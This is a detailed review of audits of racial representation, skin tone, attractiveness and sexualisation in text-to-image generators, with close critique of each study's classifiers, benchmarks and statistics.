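Flux Schnell and Imagen are about equally close to the census, and Stable Diffusion is clearly further from it. But these averages depend on which prompts the researchers chose, and they hide large differences in who appears. Flux Schnell and Imagen showed too many white people for most prompts. Stable Diffusion showed too few white people, and too many Asian people for occupations such as CEO and actor.

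### Too few Black people, and an unclear result for Latinos

All three generators consistently showed a smaller share of Black people than the census figures. The shortfall was largest for Imagen. The classifier labeled someone as Black in only 172 of its roughly 15,000 images, or 1.1 percent. Imagen fell short of the census share on every prompt where that share was above 5 percent. It did worst on places and surnames where more than 40 percent of people are Black, so even a strong hint in the prompt had little effect. For example, "A person from Baltimore" produced far too many white people.

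All three models did well on surnames that point clearly to a national origin, with a TVD below 0.1 for Schmidt, Chen and Kim. They did much worse on names such as Charles, which many Black Americans have but which doesn't signal a particular origin. This may be because captions in the training data seldom connect such names specifically with Black people, though Mucher and colleagues didn't test that.

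The models had no common pattern of over- or underrepresenting Latinos. Stable Diffusion showed too few Latinos for all three kinds of prompt, while Imagen was the only model that consistently showed too many for places. One possible explanation is that Imagen responds to a city's Latino population but not to its Black population. Another is that the classifier counted some white people in Imagen's images as Latino, which is a serious possibility given the reliability figures.

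The models also differed in how light they made the people in each group. Mucher and colleagues measured this as L*, where higher values are lighter. Imagen's images included very few people labeled Black, and those people were relatively light, averaging 50.1, compared with 48.0 in Flux Schnell's images and 31.5 in Stable Diffusion's. Imagen also made Latino and Asian people lighter than the other two models did.

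Stable Diffusion's darker faces may not be more realistic. Cook and colleagues' volunteers ranged from about 30 to 70 on the same lightness scale, so an average of 31.5 would put a typical Black person near the darkest skin in that study. Underexposure may explain some of the darkness, because Mucher and colleagues averaged the color of all visible skin without correcting for lighting. If the classifier tends to label light-skinned Black people as Latino or white, the remaining "Black" group will also look darker than it should.

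Flux Schnell tended to show Black people with lighter skin when the prompt named an occupation than when it named a place or surname. There was no statistically significant relationship between an occupation's pay and skin tone.

### Do images of Black people look more alike?

Mucher and colleagues also measured homogeneity, meaning how alike a system's images of one group are. They converted each image into two lists of numbers. One came from a version of CLIP and captures the whole picture, including its style and composition. The other came from a face-recognition model and captures the features of the face. Cosine similarity then scores how closely two such lists match, with 1 as the maximum. The researchers calculated:

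homogeneity gap = average similarity within a group − average similarity between that group and the others

If pairs of Black people in a set have an average similarity of 0.35, and pairs of one Black person and one person from another group average 0.24, the gap is 0.11. A larger gap means that members of the group look more like each other relative to how much they look like people outside it.

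Images of Black people had a larger gap than those of other racial groups in all three models. The difference was largest in Flux Schnell, where the gap for faces was 0.110, although that model's faces were otherwise the most varied. Darker skin was also associated with greater similarity. In Imagen's images, people with a skin lightness (L*) below 40 had an average facial similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for those between 40 and 55, but only 40 images were in the darker group. In Flux Schnell, the average fell from 0.342 for the darkest faces to 0.251 for the lightest.

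A user who asks for several people may get a variety of white faces but nearly the same Black face each time, and adding more Black people wouldn't fix that.

But part of the gap may come from the face-recognition models used to measure it, which can be worse at telling people apart in some groups than in others. Balestri's review of earlier work mentions US government tests in which false-positive rates differed between demographic groups by orders of magnitude. A false positive occurs when the software mistakes two different people for the same person. A model with this weakness could score Black faces as highly similar even in photographs of real people. Mucher and colleagues compared groups of generated images with each other, but not with real photographs. That comparison would show how much of the gap the software creates.

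The prompts could also make faces more repetitive. If most of a model's images of Black people come from a few place names and surnames, many of them share a prompt, and images from the same prompt tend to look alike. The largest prompt-level gaps the researchers report for Imagen were for the surnames Nguyen (0.239), Kim (0.237) and Tran (0.219), so repetitive faces aren't only a problem for Black people. The finding is consistent enough across three models to take seriously, but its size is uncertain.

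### Can a classifier recognize a Latino face?

Two members of Mucher's team checked Gemini's race labels by classifying 300 randomly chosen images themselves. They measured agreement using kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.786 between the two people and averaged 0.715 between them and Gemini. Researchers usually consider both values substantial agreement.

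For the Hispanic category, the value was only 0.463. (This is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.) To see what that means, suppose that the raters call 10 percent of the images Hispanic. When one rater chooses "Hispanic", the probability that another does the same is:

0.10 + 0.463 × (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.52

That is barely better than a coin toss, and it would be only slightly higher if the raters used the label for 20 percent of the images.

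In 59 percent of the disagreements about Hispanic people, the other label was "White", and in 33 percent it was "Asian". Gemini was more likely than the human raters to choose "Hispanic" for people the raters considered white. This could reverse a finding. For example, if 18 percent of a city's residents are Latino, and human raters would label a generator's images of the city 60 percent white and 15 percent Latino, the generator shows too few Latinos. But if Gemini labels one in ten of those white people Latino, the Latino share becomes 21 percent, and the generator appears to show too many.

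Imagen's apparent surplus of Latinos for place prompts could therefore be an artifact of this error. Stable Diffusion's shortage is harder to dismiss, because the same error would have made it look smaller than it was.

The remaining 8 percent of the disagreements involved "Black" or "Other". High agreement shows only that raters share the same idea of what a group looks like, so it doesn't show that they classified Afro-Latinos well. The question allowed only one category. If all three raters chose "Black" for a dark-skinned Dominican, they would agree perfectly, but the data would not record that the person is Latino.

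Latino faces have been hard to classify in other tests too. Kärkkäinen and Joo's *FairFace* (2019) introduced a racially balanced set of face photographs and a classifier that many auditors still use. Averaged over three outside test sets, the classifier correctly identified 93 percent of white faces, 82 percent of Black faces and 25 percent of Latino faces. Wei and colleagues originally planned to report Latinos separately, but found the classifier too unreliable and combined them with Indian and Middle Eastern people as "Others". The 19 people they asked to label faces identified white, Black and Asian faces correctly 89 to 97 percent of the time, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another.

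A better classifier can't fully solve this, because Latino is not a visual category. Mucher and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Hispanic people can have any appearance, although people often associate one look with them. In practice, a classifier counts people as Latino if they have that look, so a generator that depicts Latinos accurately can score worse than one that stereotypes them.

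In an invented city, 200 of every 1,000 residents are Latino, and the classifier labels 80 of them white, 50 Black and 70 Latino. If a generator reproduced the city's residents perfectly, the classifier would count 7 percent Latinos instead of 20 percent, and too many white and Black people. Another generator could give 200 of its 1,000 people the same brown skin and straight black hair. The classifier would count exactly 20 percent Latinos, and the audit would find nothing wrong.

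Balestri's 1.5 percent is therefore best understood as the share of generated people whom DeepFace classified as Latino. Some of the thousands of faces it labeled white could just as well be Argentine, Cuban or light-skinned Mexican, and a generated person has no family or birthplace to check. Comparing the images' skin tones with the PERLA survey data would at least avoid having to decide who looks Latino.

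### Which population is the right comparison?

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of fairness audits, finds that most use as their benchmark either equal shares for every group or each group's actual share of a population, such as the workers in an occupation. It criticizes audits that adopt equal shares without good justification. With the four named groups that Mucher and colleagues used, equal shares would mean 25 percent Latinos and 25 percent Black people in every set of images, whether the prompt mentions Miami or Berlin.

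Actual population shares depend on the country and on how it classifies people, so they are less objective than they seem. The table compares Balestri's combined results with Wei and colleagues' estimates of world population shares and with Brazil's 2022 census.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Balestri's images | 96.4% | 1.2% |
| World | about 11% | 16.9% |
| Brazil, counting only *preta* as Black | 43.5% | 10.2% |
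| Brazil, counting *preta* and *parda* as Black | 43.5% | 55.5% |

White people are heavily over-represented under every benchmark. The shortage of Black people ranges from 9 to 54 percentage points, and most of that range comes from one decision about how to count *parda* Brazilians, for whom DeepFace has no corresponding label.

No global statistics on race exist, so Wei and colleagues estimated the world figure by assigning whole regions to a single group, with census corrections for multiracial countries such as the United States and Canada. They counted sub-Saharan Africa as Black, and Latin America and the Caribbean as "Others". Unless the census corrections cover them, Black Brazilians, Colombians and Dominicans are missing from the 16.9 percent counted as Black. Including them would raise the benchmark and make the generators' shortfall larger.

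For other results, the choice of comparison population can change the conclusion. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo overrepresents Asian people relative to the US population, but Mucher and colleagues point out that its output is closer to the world population, which has a much larger share of Asian people. About 90 percent of the people generated by Hunyuan, a Chinese model, are Asian, which is extremely skewed compared with the world population but much less unusual compared with China's. The output of the other three Chinese models that Wei and colleagues tested doesn't resemble China's population either.

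Comparing generated images with a country's census also requires assuming that the prompt refers to that country. This is reasonable for "a person from Baltimore", but less clearly so for "a person who works as a lawyer", which someone in Bogotá or Lagos could also type, or for a surname common in several countries. Applying US figures to such prompts treats the American population as the default, which is close to what the auditors criticize the generators for doing.

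Finally, census figures record how people identify themselves, while the image labels record how a face looks to someone else. In census data that count Latinos of any race as Latino, an Afro-Latina from New York is counted as Latina, but a generated image of a woman who looks like her would probably be labeled Black. Where many Afro-Latinos live, this mismatch makes a generator appear to underrepresent Black people less than it does and Latinos more than it does.

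## Do words about money, beauty or stigma change a generated person's skin tone?

Words about money change the skin tone of generated people. When researchers asked two leading commercial generators for someone from a "low income family" rather than a "high income family", the average skin tone was about one and a half steps darker on the Monk skin-tone scale. The evidence on stigma and beauty is more mixed. Some unflattering words are associated with darker skin and others with lighter skin, and the tests of the word "beautiful" lack a comparison that would isolate its effect.

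### High-income and low-income families

Maurya and colleagues chose 210 occupations, starting from an international list of job titles, and wrote four prompts for each. A typical prompt asked for a hyperrealistic portrait of a barista from a low income family, facing the camera for a government ID card. Half of the prompts said "high" instead of "low", and half of the prompts at each income level also specified no make-up, a neutral expression and a plain background. They sent every prompt once to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GPT-5 Image Mini and Grok 2 Image. They report 2,515 usable portraits out of 2,520, although subtracting the 15 failed or invalid images they mention would leave 2,505. The vision-language model GPT-5 mini then rated each portrait's skin tone on the Monk scale.

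Across the three generators, 96.4 percent of the high-income portraits showed people with light skin (Monk 1 to 5), compared with 69.4 percent of the low-income ones.

| | Gemini | GPT-5 | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Monk tone, high income | 2.88 | 3.52 | 4.26 |
| Average Monk tone, low income | 4.42 | 5.13 | 5.06 |
| Difference | −1.54 | −1.61 | −0.79 |
| Cohen's d | −1.57 | −1.82 | −0.70 |
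| Light portraits, high income | 100% | 97.9% | 91.4% |
| Light portraits, low income | 83.7% | 59.7% | 65.0% |

Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within the groups. For Gemini, the variance in skin tone was 0.67 among the high-income portraits and 1.26 among the low-income ones, so the calculation is:

typical spread = √[(0.67 + 1.26) / 2] ≈ 0.98

d = (2.88 − 4.42) / 0.98 ≈ −1.57

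The minus sign means the high-income portraits had lower Monk numbers, which indicate lighter skin. If the tones in both groups followed bell curves with this spread, a randomly chosen low-income portrait would show darker skin than a randomly chosen high-income one about 87 percent of the time.

Researchers usually call a d of 0.8 large, so Gemini's and GPT-5's values are very large. They are that large partly because these generators vary skin tone so little. If Gemini's portraits had a typical spread of two Monk steps instead of one, the same 1.54-step gap would give a d of only −0.77.

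The percentages and the averages also rank the generators differently. Gemini's average moved almost twice as far as Grok's, but its share of light portraits fell by 16 percentage points, compared with 26 for Grok. Gemini's high-income portraits were so pale that most of its low-income portraits, which were a step and a half darker on average, were still on the light side of the cut-off. GPT-5's low-income average was very close to the cut-off, so its percentage is especially sensitive to rating errors. The averages therefore measure the size of the effect better.

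A few very dark portraits don't explain those averages. Maurya and colleagues also calculated how far the whole distribution of skin tones moved, and for all three generators the result matches the difference in averages. This can happen only if, for any cutoff between light and dark, the share of dark portraits is at least as large in the low-income set as in the high-income set.

### Did the judge see skin or wealth?

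GPT-5 mini was given the whole portrait, so it may have rated people who looked rich as lighter-skinned, as Mexican survey interviewers did. Part of the income gap would then come from its ratings and not from the image generators.

With the plainer prompts, which asked for no make-up and a plain background, the income gap shrank from 1.65 to 1.43 steps for Gemini, from 1.69 to 1.52 for GPT-5 and from 0.95 to 0.64 for Grok. None of these reductions is statistically clear. Scenery and make-up therefore seem to explain little of the gap, but clothing and hairstyles could still vary. The researchers have published the portraits, so someone could crop the faces or measure the skin pixels directly.

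Apparent race could also have influenced the model that rated the portraits, as it influenced Cook and colleagues' human raters. If the low-income portraits more often showed people who looked Black, and the model tended to rate Black faces as darker, a small difference in skin color could have become a gap of one and a half steps. Even then, the word "low" would have changed who appeared in the picture.

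Maurya and colleagues say in their introduction that comparisons within occupations confirm the effect, but they acknowledge in their limitations that they pooled the portraits instead of comparing the two income levels within each occupation. A different mix of jobs still can't have caused the average gap, because every occupation appeared equally often with both income levels. Pairing the portraits would have shown whether income changes them in nearly every job or only in some.

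The paper also says that generators "amplify" stereotypes, but showing this would require comparing their images with a real population, and the prompts name no country. A large share of the world's low-income families live in Africa and South Asia, so an accurate worldwide sample would also show darker skin in the low-income group.

Gemini produced about 420 high-income portraits, and none was darker than Monk 5. In Woo-Mora's Latin American data, the link between skin tone and income is weak enough that many well-off people have dark skin, but a user who asks Gemini for a high-income family is unlikely to see any of them.

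### Does the job alone have the same effect?

Maurya and colleagues also ranked the occupations by average skin tone, combining both income levels. The ten lightest averaged 3.36 and included pharmacists, business analysts and data scientists. The ten darkest averaged 5.25 and included auto rickshaw drivers, herdsmen and shepherds.

Much of that 1.89-step gap could be due to chance. Each occupation's average comes from only 12 portraits, and portraits made with the same generator and type of prompt vary by about one Monk step. Averages of 12 would differ by about 0.3 steps even if every job had the same true average, and picking the ten lightest and ten darkest of 210 such averages would produce a gap of roughly 1.2 steps. The kinds of job at each end still suggest a real pattern, because chance wouldn't sort occupations by status. There are exceptions, such as "plumber junior", which was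 among the lightest occupations for all three generators.

Some job titles also indicate a region, because the researchers replaced some standard titles with local ones, such as "boda boda driver" (an East African motorcycle taxi driver). Dark skin in those portraits may accurately reflect the region rather than the job's status. The researchers say they took local titles from Western, Asian and African countries and mention none from Latin America, so the ranking doesn't show how generators depict, for example, a Mexican street vendor.

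Mucher and colleagues found no significant link between a job's pay and skin lightness, but their question was narrower. Their prompts to Flux Schnell named an occupation without mentioning income, and they compared the job's median US earnings with the skin lightness of only those people whom a classifier had labeled Black. If a generator showed mostly white lawyers and mostly Black cleaners, but its Black lawyers and Black cleaners had the same range of skin tones, the test by Maurya and colleagues would detect a difference between the two jobs, while the test by Mucher and colleagues would not. Gender may also have hidden a relationship with pay, since some lower-paid jobs that people associate with women, such as nail technician and nursing assistant, had relatively light-skinned workers.

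Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased, Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) examined 300 Stable Diffusion images for each of 14 prompts and reported that images of well-paid jobs mostly showed people with lighter skin. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) also examined occupations, using 8,000 images from four versions of Stable Diffusion, but measured apparent race instead of skin tone. The share of people who looked white rose slightly, from 56.7 percent in version 1.5 to 62.0 percent in version 3 Medium.

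The occupations with the lowest white shares in that audit were social worker (46.8 percent), construction worker (49.5), mechanic (50.2) and engineer (50.5), which are not all low-paid jobs. The classifier labeled many people in technical jobs Asian, which lowers the white share for engineers but doesn't mean the job is depicted as poorly paid. Comparing only white and non-white shares can therefore miss a ranking by skin tone or suggest one that doesn't exist.

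### Poverty, crime and other stigmas

In an early experiment, negative words did not consistently produce darker skin, which contradicts the idea that a general link between the two explains the income result. *A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023) used DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 12 portraits for each of 32 adjectives. "Poor" tended to produce darker-skinned men in all three systems. However, "threatening" was associated with lighter skin in DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, as was "untrustworthy" in DALL-E 2 and "dishonest" in Stable Diffusion. Twelve portraits per word are too few to be conclusive about any one adjective, but the result for "poor" is notable because it appeared in three separately built systems.

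Wilson and colleagues ran a much larger test, using a list psychologists had compiled of 93 stigmatized identities, or traits that lower a person's standing in society. The list includes illnesses, disabilities, drug use, criminal records, minority religions, poverty, and seven racial and ethnic identities, among them Latina or Latino. The researchers also generated images of "a person" with no stigma named. The table shows the average skin lightness (L*) for some of these groups in three versions of Stable Diffusion, where higher values mean lighter skin.

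| Identity in the prompt | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stigma named | 66.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| All 93 stigmatized identities | 66.6 | 59.5 | 57.4 |
| Disabilities (11 prompts) | 69.7 | 62.0 | 61.0 |
| Drug use (5 prompts) | 66.9 | 61.9 | 57.5 |
| Less than a high school education | 70.3 | 60.2 | 63.3 |
| Race or ethnicity (7 prompts) | 62.2 | 54.8 | 48.9 |
| Working class or poor | 61.2 | 52.9 | 38.1 |

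Stable Diffusion XL produced skin tones 13.53 percent darker than version 1.5. This is a drop of nine points, or a little more than one Monk step by Cook and colleagues' measurements. Wilson and colleagues interpret the darkening as a growing association between stigma and dark skin.

Most of the drop is unrelated to stigma, since images with no stigma named also darkened by 8.5 points over the same versions. In XL, images of the 93 stigmatized identities averaged less than one point darker than the image of an ordinary person, and in version 2.1 they were slightly lighter. Naming a disability or a lack of schooling made the skin lighter than naming no stigma.

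Poverty stands out again in XL, where a person described as "working class or poor" was 20 points darker than a person described without any stigma, a gap of almost three Monk steps. That figure comes from a single prompt and 50 images, and the generator may have imitated the dim look of documentary photographs of poverty. The prompts asked for daylight, but that may not have prevented this, and Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that lighting could differ between identities. Still, three studies using different generators and different skin measurements have now found darker skin for prompts about poverty.

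### Why darker output isn't always fairer

Between versions 2.1 and XL, dark skin became more common where people already expect it, but the skin of an ordinary "person" did not darken at all. The average for people described as Black or African American fell from 45.9 to 32.7 (lower is darker), close to the darkest skin that Cook and colleagues measured among their volunteers. The average for "working class or poor" fell by 15 points. So although generators show too few dark-skinned people, a darker average is not necessarily an improvement.

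The skin tones also became less varied. Wilson and colleagues measured how far each face's color was from the average for its prompt, using the color difference ΔE. For a person with no stigma named, the typical distance was about 8 in version 1.5 and 4.8 in XL. Viewers may not notice differences below 5. About two thirds of the XL images of stigmatized people were also below that level, so users would often see what looks like one skin tone repeated.

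The spread of lightness in XL's images was 19 to 32 percent smaller than in three collections of real photographs, CelebAMask-HQ, FFHQ and the Chicago Face Database. Hue in XL's images varied less than in the first two collections but more than in the Chicago Face Database.

Wilson and colleagues also report that versions 2.1 and XL gave multiracial people dark skin. They call this hypodescent, the practice of assigning a person of mixed ancestry to the group with lower status. This would matter for Latin America, where tens of millions of people identify as mixed, but the evidence is weak. The researchers count an L* of 60 or less as dark, and by that standard the average person was also dark in both versions when the prompt named no stigma. To show hypodescent, they would need to compare the images with the skin tones of real multiracial people.

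Grammar can have a similar effect to a stigmatizing word. Williams, Fitzmorris and colleagues (2024), in *DrawL*, wrote 607 pairs of prompts that differed by a grammatical feature of African American English, such as "a person who finna" instead of "a person who is about to". They made versions of each pair for a man, a woman and a person, and generated four images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Overall, the dialect prompts produced darker skin. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strength of the association was 0.27 for all features together and 0.73 for "finna".

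By contrast, prompts with "ain't" or a double verb such as "should ought to" gave slightly lighter skin, which the researchers attribute to the use of both features in mostly white regional dialects. The generator had apparently learned to associate ways of writing with the people who tend to use them. At least one published pair of prompts also changes "they" to "she", so grammar wasn't always the only difference. Neither this test nor the one with 93 stigmas appears to have been repeated on the generators people use today.

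### Prompts that ask for beauty

Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation by *The Washington Post* in which only 9 percent of the images of "a beautiful woman" from Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion showed dark skin. Measuring the effect of "beautiful" requires comparing that figure with the same generators' figure for "a woman". The word would have made no difference if that second figure were also 9 percent, but a large difference if it were 25 percent.

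A Brazilian experiment has the same limitation. In *Illustrating Classic Brazilian Books using a Text-To-Image Diffusion Model*, Mahlow, Zanella and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion XL to illustrate seven literary works from 1875 to 1915, with five prompts per book and 300 images per prompt. One prompt described Aurélia, the heroine of José de Alencar's novel *Senhora*, as a young, "very beautiful" woman standing at a window while suitors pass in carriages and on foot. The prompt did not mention skin color, but all 300 images showed a white woman.

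All 300 images showed white women, so the true rate of non-white women for this prompt is probably below 1 percent. But the prompt didn't mention Brazil, and its carriages and suitors may suggest nineteenth-century Europe. The researchers didn't try the scene without "very beautiful", or with "Brazilian" added. The result shows what a Brazilian reader would get by describing the scene faithfully, but not whether the cause was the mention of beauty, the historical setting or the generator's usual tendency to depict white people.

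Another prompt from the same project comes closer to testing Brazil itself, because it places the civil servant from Lima Barreto's *O Triste Fim de Policarpo Quaresma* in nineteenth-century Rio de Janeiro. Mahlow and colleagues name that book as another example of the generator's tendency to produce white characters, but they give no count. They also wrote a prompt for a beautiful, rich widow in Rio with "dark skin", but they don't report how often the generator followed that instruction, which would have been a useful comparison.

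### Who looks attractive when nobody asks for beauty

Alvero and colleagues instead named a group of people in the prompt, without mentioning beauty, and measured how attractive the generated faces were. Their October 2026 audit covered 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026. Each prompt combined one of 14 racial, ethnic or national terms with "male" or "female" and one of eight jobs, such as doctor or cook. The terms included "Hispanic/Latino", "Mexican" and "Brazilian". Each generator made five images per combination, or 1,120 in total.

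Three computer models then scored the faces for attractiveness. Developers had trained two on people's attractiveness ratings and the third on labels for photographs of celebrities. One scorer ranked White faces first and another ranked Korean faces first, but all three ranked Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces in the bottom three, with Nigerian faces last. The two main scorers rated White faces above Black faces for each of the 27 generators.

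Mexican faces scored lower than Hispanic/Latino faces. Since Mexicans are Latino, the generators must associate the national label with a different appearance. The researchers don't discuss where Brazilian faces ranked, although "Brazilian" can't have been in the bottom three. Images also differed greatly within a nationality. Of the examples the researchers present, a Mexican pharmacist from Playground 2.5 was among the highest-scoring, and a Mexican retail worker from Midjourney was among the lowest.

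Automated beauty scorers might themselves favor White faces, so Alvero and colleagues also applied them to photographs of real people. The table shows how much higher White faces scored than Black faces. Each scorer has its own scale, so the figures are comparable across a row but not down a column. The last column adjusts for apparent age, skin lightness, facial fat and blur.

| Scorer | Photographs | Generated faces | Generated faces, adjusted |
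|---|---|---|---|
| SCUT | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| MEBeauty | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| CelebA/SwinFace | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The gap was wider among generated faces under all three scorers, so a scorer's fixed preference for White faces can't explain all of it. The comparison can't rule out that a scorer responds more strongly to the same flattering change, such as smoother skin, on a White face than on a Black one.

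According to the paper's summary, groups associated with darker skin tended to score lower, but adjusting for measured skin lightness and the other three characteristics hardly changed the gap between White faces and Black or Nigerian faces under the two main scorers. The generators seem to have made faces less conventionally attractive when the prompt included "Black", whatever the exact shade of the skin. That is closer to racial bias than to colorism, in which each darker tone would lower the score. The researchers didn't run this adjustment for other comparisons, so skin tone could still account for the gap between "Mexican" and "Hispanic/Latino".

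Job status made little difference to the gap between White and Black faces under the SCUT scorer. The gap was 0.60 for doctors, lawyers, veterinarians and pharmacists, and 0.63 for cooks, construction workers, nurses and retail workers.

The scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings of the same faces, so they can't replace human opinion. SCUT, the researchers' main scorer, also narrowly missed the standard they had set in advance. The agreement of three different scorers on the lowest-ranked groups is therefore more informative than the size of any one gap.

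### What the faces do to real job candidates

Alvero and colleagues use "transmit" to describe an effect on viewers, which they tested in a hiring experiment. They asked 570 US adults to evaluate applicants for a customer service job. Each participant saw eight profiles with either ordinary photographs, slightly retouched versions of them, or generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive. Every participant also saw the same 12 profiles of real candidates, mixed in with the eight.

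People who had seen the generated faces advanced the 12 real candidates to an interview 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 77.4 percent for people who had seen ordinary photographs. They also rated the candidates about 0.15 points lower on hireability and 0.17 points lower on trustworthiness, on seven-point scales. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The evidence is strongest for trustworthiness, while the other two results only just pass the usual threshold for statistical significance.

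Attractiveness may not be the cause. The generated faces averaged 5.75 out of 7 for attractiveness and the ordinary photographs 2.99, but the sets also differed in polish and in the groups they showed. The generated set included two Brazilians, two Indians and one Black person, while the photographs included two White people, two Black people and one Latino. The retouching was too mild to separate attractiveness from the other differences. The researchers also chose unusually attractive generated faces, so a typical set might have a weaker effect.

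The experiment shows that generated faces can make people judge real candidates more harshly, at least within a single session. The main analysis combines all 12 candidates, so it doesn't show whether the effect was larger for Black or Latino candidates than for white ones.

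## Are Latin American and Black women sexualised more than other women?

In the most detailed test, Stable Diffusion 2.1 sexualized women from Venezuela, Colombia, Peru and Mexico far more than women from the United States or the United Kingdom. There is less evidence on Black women, and it is mixed. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between nationalities on a generator released in 2025 or 2026, so the main results are for an older system.

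Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) came across the sexualisation of women of colour by accident while studying whom Stable Diffusion depicts when the prompt is only "a person" (*'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*).

### Whom "a person" resembles

All 136 of their prompts began with "a front-facing photo of", followed by a person, a man, a woman or a person of nonbinary gender. Each of these four descriptions was used once with no location and once with each of six continents and 27 countries. The researchers generated 50 images per prompt, with new random noise for each image, and never reran a prompt.

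The researchers compared two prompts by pairing every image from one with every image from the other and averaging the CLIP similarity of the 2,500 pairs. Images of "a person" were most similar to images of a person from the United States (0.77) and the United Kingdom (0.76). Similarity was much lower for Mexico (0.47), Brazil and Colombia (both 0.46), and Peru and Venezuela (both 0.42), and lower still for Ethiopia (0.34) and Papua New Guinea (0.31). The researchers also judged the similarity of image pairs by eye, and their judgments agreed closely with the CLIP scores.

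The paper's title describes the default person as a light-skinned, Western man. The evidence for "Western" is strong, but the evidence for "man" is weaker, because "a person" scored 0.64 when compared with "a man" and 0.59 when compared with "a woman". Skin tone is harder to isolate because CLIP's scores reflect the whole picture. Argentina, for example, scored 0.44, slightly below Brazil, although a much larger share of Argentines are of European descent. Ghosh and Caliskan saw light skin in the images closest to "a person" and dark skin in the most distant ones, but they did not measure skin tone.

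### Scores by nationality

Stable Diffusion has a safety filter that replaces any image it classifies as NSFW ("not safe for work") with a black square. Ghosh and Caliskan noticed the squares with prompts such as "woman from Colombia" and "woman from Venezuela". They report an average of 7 to 10 black squares per 50 images for women from Latin America and some other regions. But they also count 17 among the 150 images for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru, which is fewer than 6 per 50, so the exact rate is unclear.

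They then used a separate NSFW classifier, a model that scores how sexual an image is. It gives each image a probability for each of five classes: "porn", "hentai" (pornographic drawings), "sexy" (sexually explicit images that aren't pornography), "drawings" and "neutral". The table shows the paper's averages for 11 countries, with their totals added.

| Prompt | "Sexy" | "Neutral" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
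| Woman from Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| Woman from Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 | 1.24 |
| Woman from Peru | 0.63 | 0.51 | 1.14 |
| Woman from Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 | 1.20 |
| Woman from India | 0.39 | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Woman from the USA | 0.32 | 0.69 | 1.01 |
| Woman from Egypt | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Woman from Australia | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Woman from the UK | 0.16 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| Woman from Ethiopia | 0.14 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
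| Woman from Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 | 1.03 |

When the prompt asked for "a woman" without naming a country, the average "sexy" score was 0.26, compared with 0.04 for prompts about men. Every prompt asked for the same kind of front-facing photo, but the researchers saw that American and European women mostly appeared in headshots, while the pictures of Latin American women showed more of the body and emphasized the breasts and hips.

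Even if all 17 blocked images had scored 1, the combined average for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru would have risen only from 0.71 to about 0.74, assuming the researchers left those images out of the average.

Ghosh and Caliskan also describe Indian and Egyptian women as highly sexualized, but their scores provide little support for this. Egyptian women scored lower than American women, and Indian women only slightly higher. The researchers count an image as NSFW when its "sexy" score is higher than its "neutral" score, and on average only images of women from the four Latin American countries meet that standard. The evidence for Egypt is the black squares and what the researchers saw in the pictures.

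Ethiopian women scored about as low as British women, and far lower than Mexican or Peruvian women. If darker skin alone led the generator to sexualize women, Ethiopian women should have scored higher than those two groups. The pattern fits stereotypes about particular nationalities better than a general effect of skin tone. Skin tone could still matter within a nationality, but nobody has checked whether the darker-skinned Colombian women in these images scored differently from the lighter-skinned ones.

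The researchers also generated images of women from Brazil, Argentina, Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa but don't report the scores for these images, which would help answer the question. They have published the images, so someone else could score them.

### Averages that add up to more than 1

The average "sexy" and "neutral" scores in the table add up to more than 1 for nine of the 11 countries, which should not be possible. *Large image datasets* (2020), which used the same type of classifier, describes its outputs as softmax values. These add up to 1 for each image, so the two averages together should never exceed 1. Rounding could explain the American total of 1.01, but not the Colombian total of 1.24.

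The paper doesn't explain this. It says each average covers 2,500 values, but 50 images produce only 50 values per class. The 2,500 figure may have come from the similarity test, which did have that many values per comparison. Averaging each class over a different set of images could produce such totals, but the paper doesn't mention doing that. It also gives the British "sexy" score as 0.16 in the table and 0.11 in the text.

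The November 2023 revision still contains these figures, and Ghosh and Caliskan's conference poster gives no scores. An article by the University of Washington (2023), where both researchers work, repeats the scores for Venezuela, Japan and the United Kingdom without comment.

The ranking holds up better than the scores themselves. Suppose that only the "neutral" column is correct. Subtracting it from 1 gives the most that all the other classes together could account for:

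| Woman from | 1 − "neutral" |
|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.71 |
| Colombia | 0.49 |
| Peru | 0.49 |
| Mexico | 0.42 |
| USA | 0.31 |
| India | 0.23 |
| UK | 0.11 |
| Ethiopia | 0.09 |

The four Latin American countries still come first, and Ethiopia is still close to the United Kingdom, but India drops below the United States. The gap between Mexican and American women shrinks from 0.30 to 0.11, so the published scores are a poor guide to the size of the differences.

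### Bias in the classifier

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) found in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* that three common NSFW classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men, even in everyday scenes. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) found the same bias in two of the three classifiers it tested on artworks.

This bias makes comparisons between women and men unreliable, but it matters less when every prompt asks for a woman. A skin-tone bias would matter more, and Leu and colleagues also found that the classifiers tended to make mistakes on people with lighter skin and on younger people. If those mistakes are mostly false alarms, the scores for British women are too high relative to those for Ethiopian women, and Ethiopian women could be sexualized more than British women by a wider margin than the table suggests.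 The same bias would not explain why Latin American women scored so far above British women, unless the Latin American women looked much younger.

Ghosh and Caliskan defend their classifier by citing earlier research in which it missed images that people considered NSFW, and argue that it therefore understates the problem. That is a good answer to the concern that it flags too many images overall, but its errors could still differ between nationalities. They say the earlier research used a dataset of light-skinned people, so it can't show how the classifier handles women from Peru or Ethiopia.

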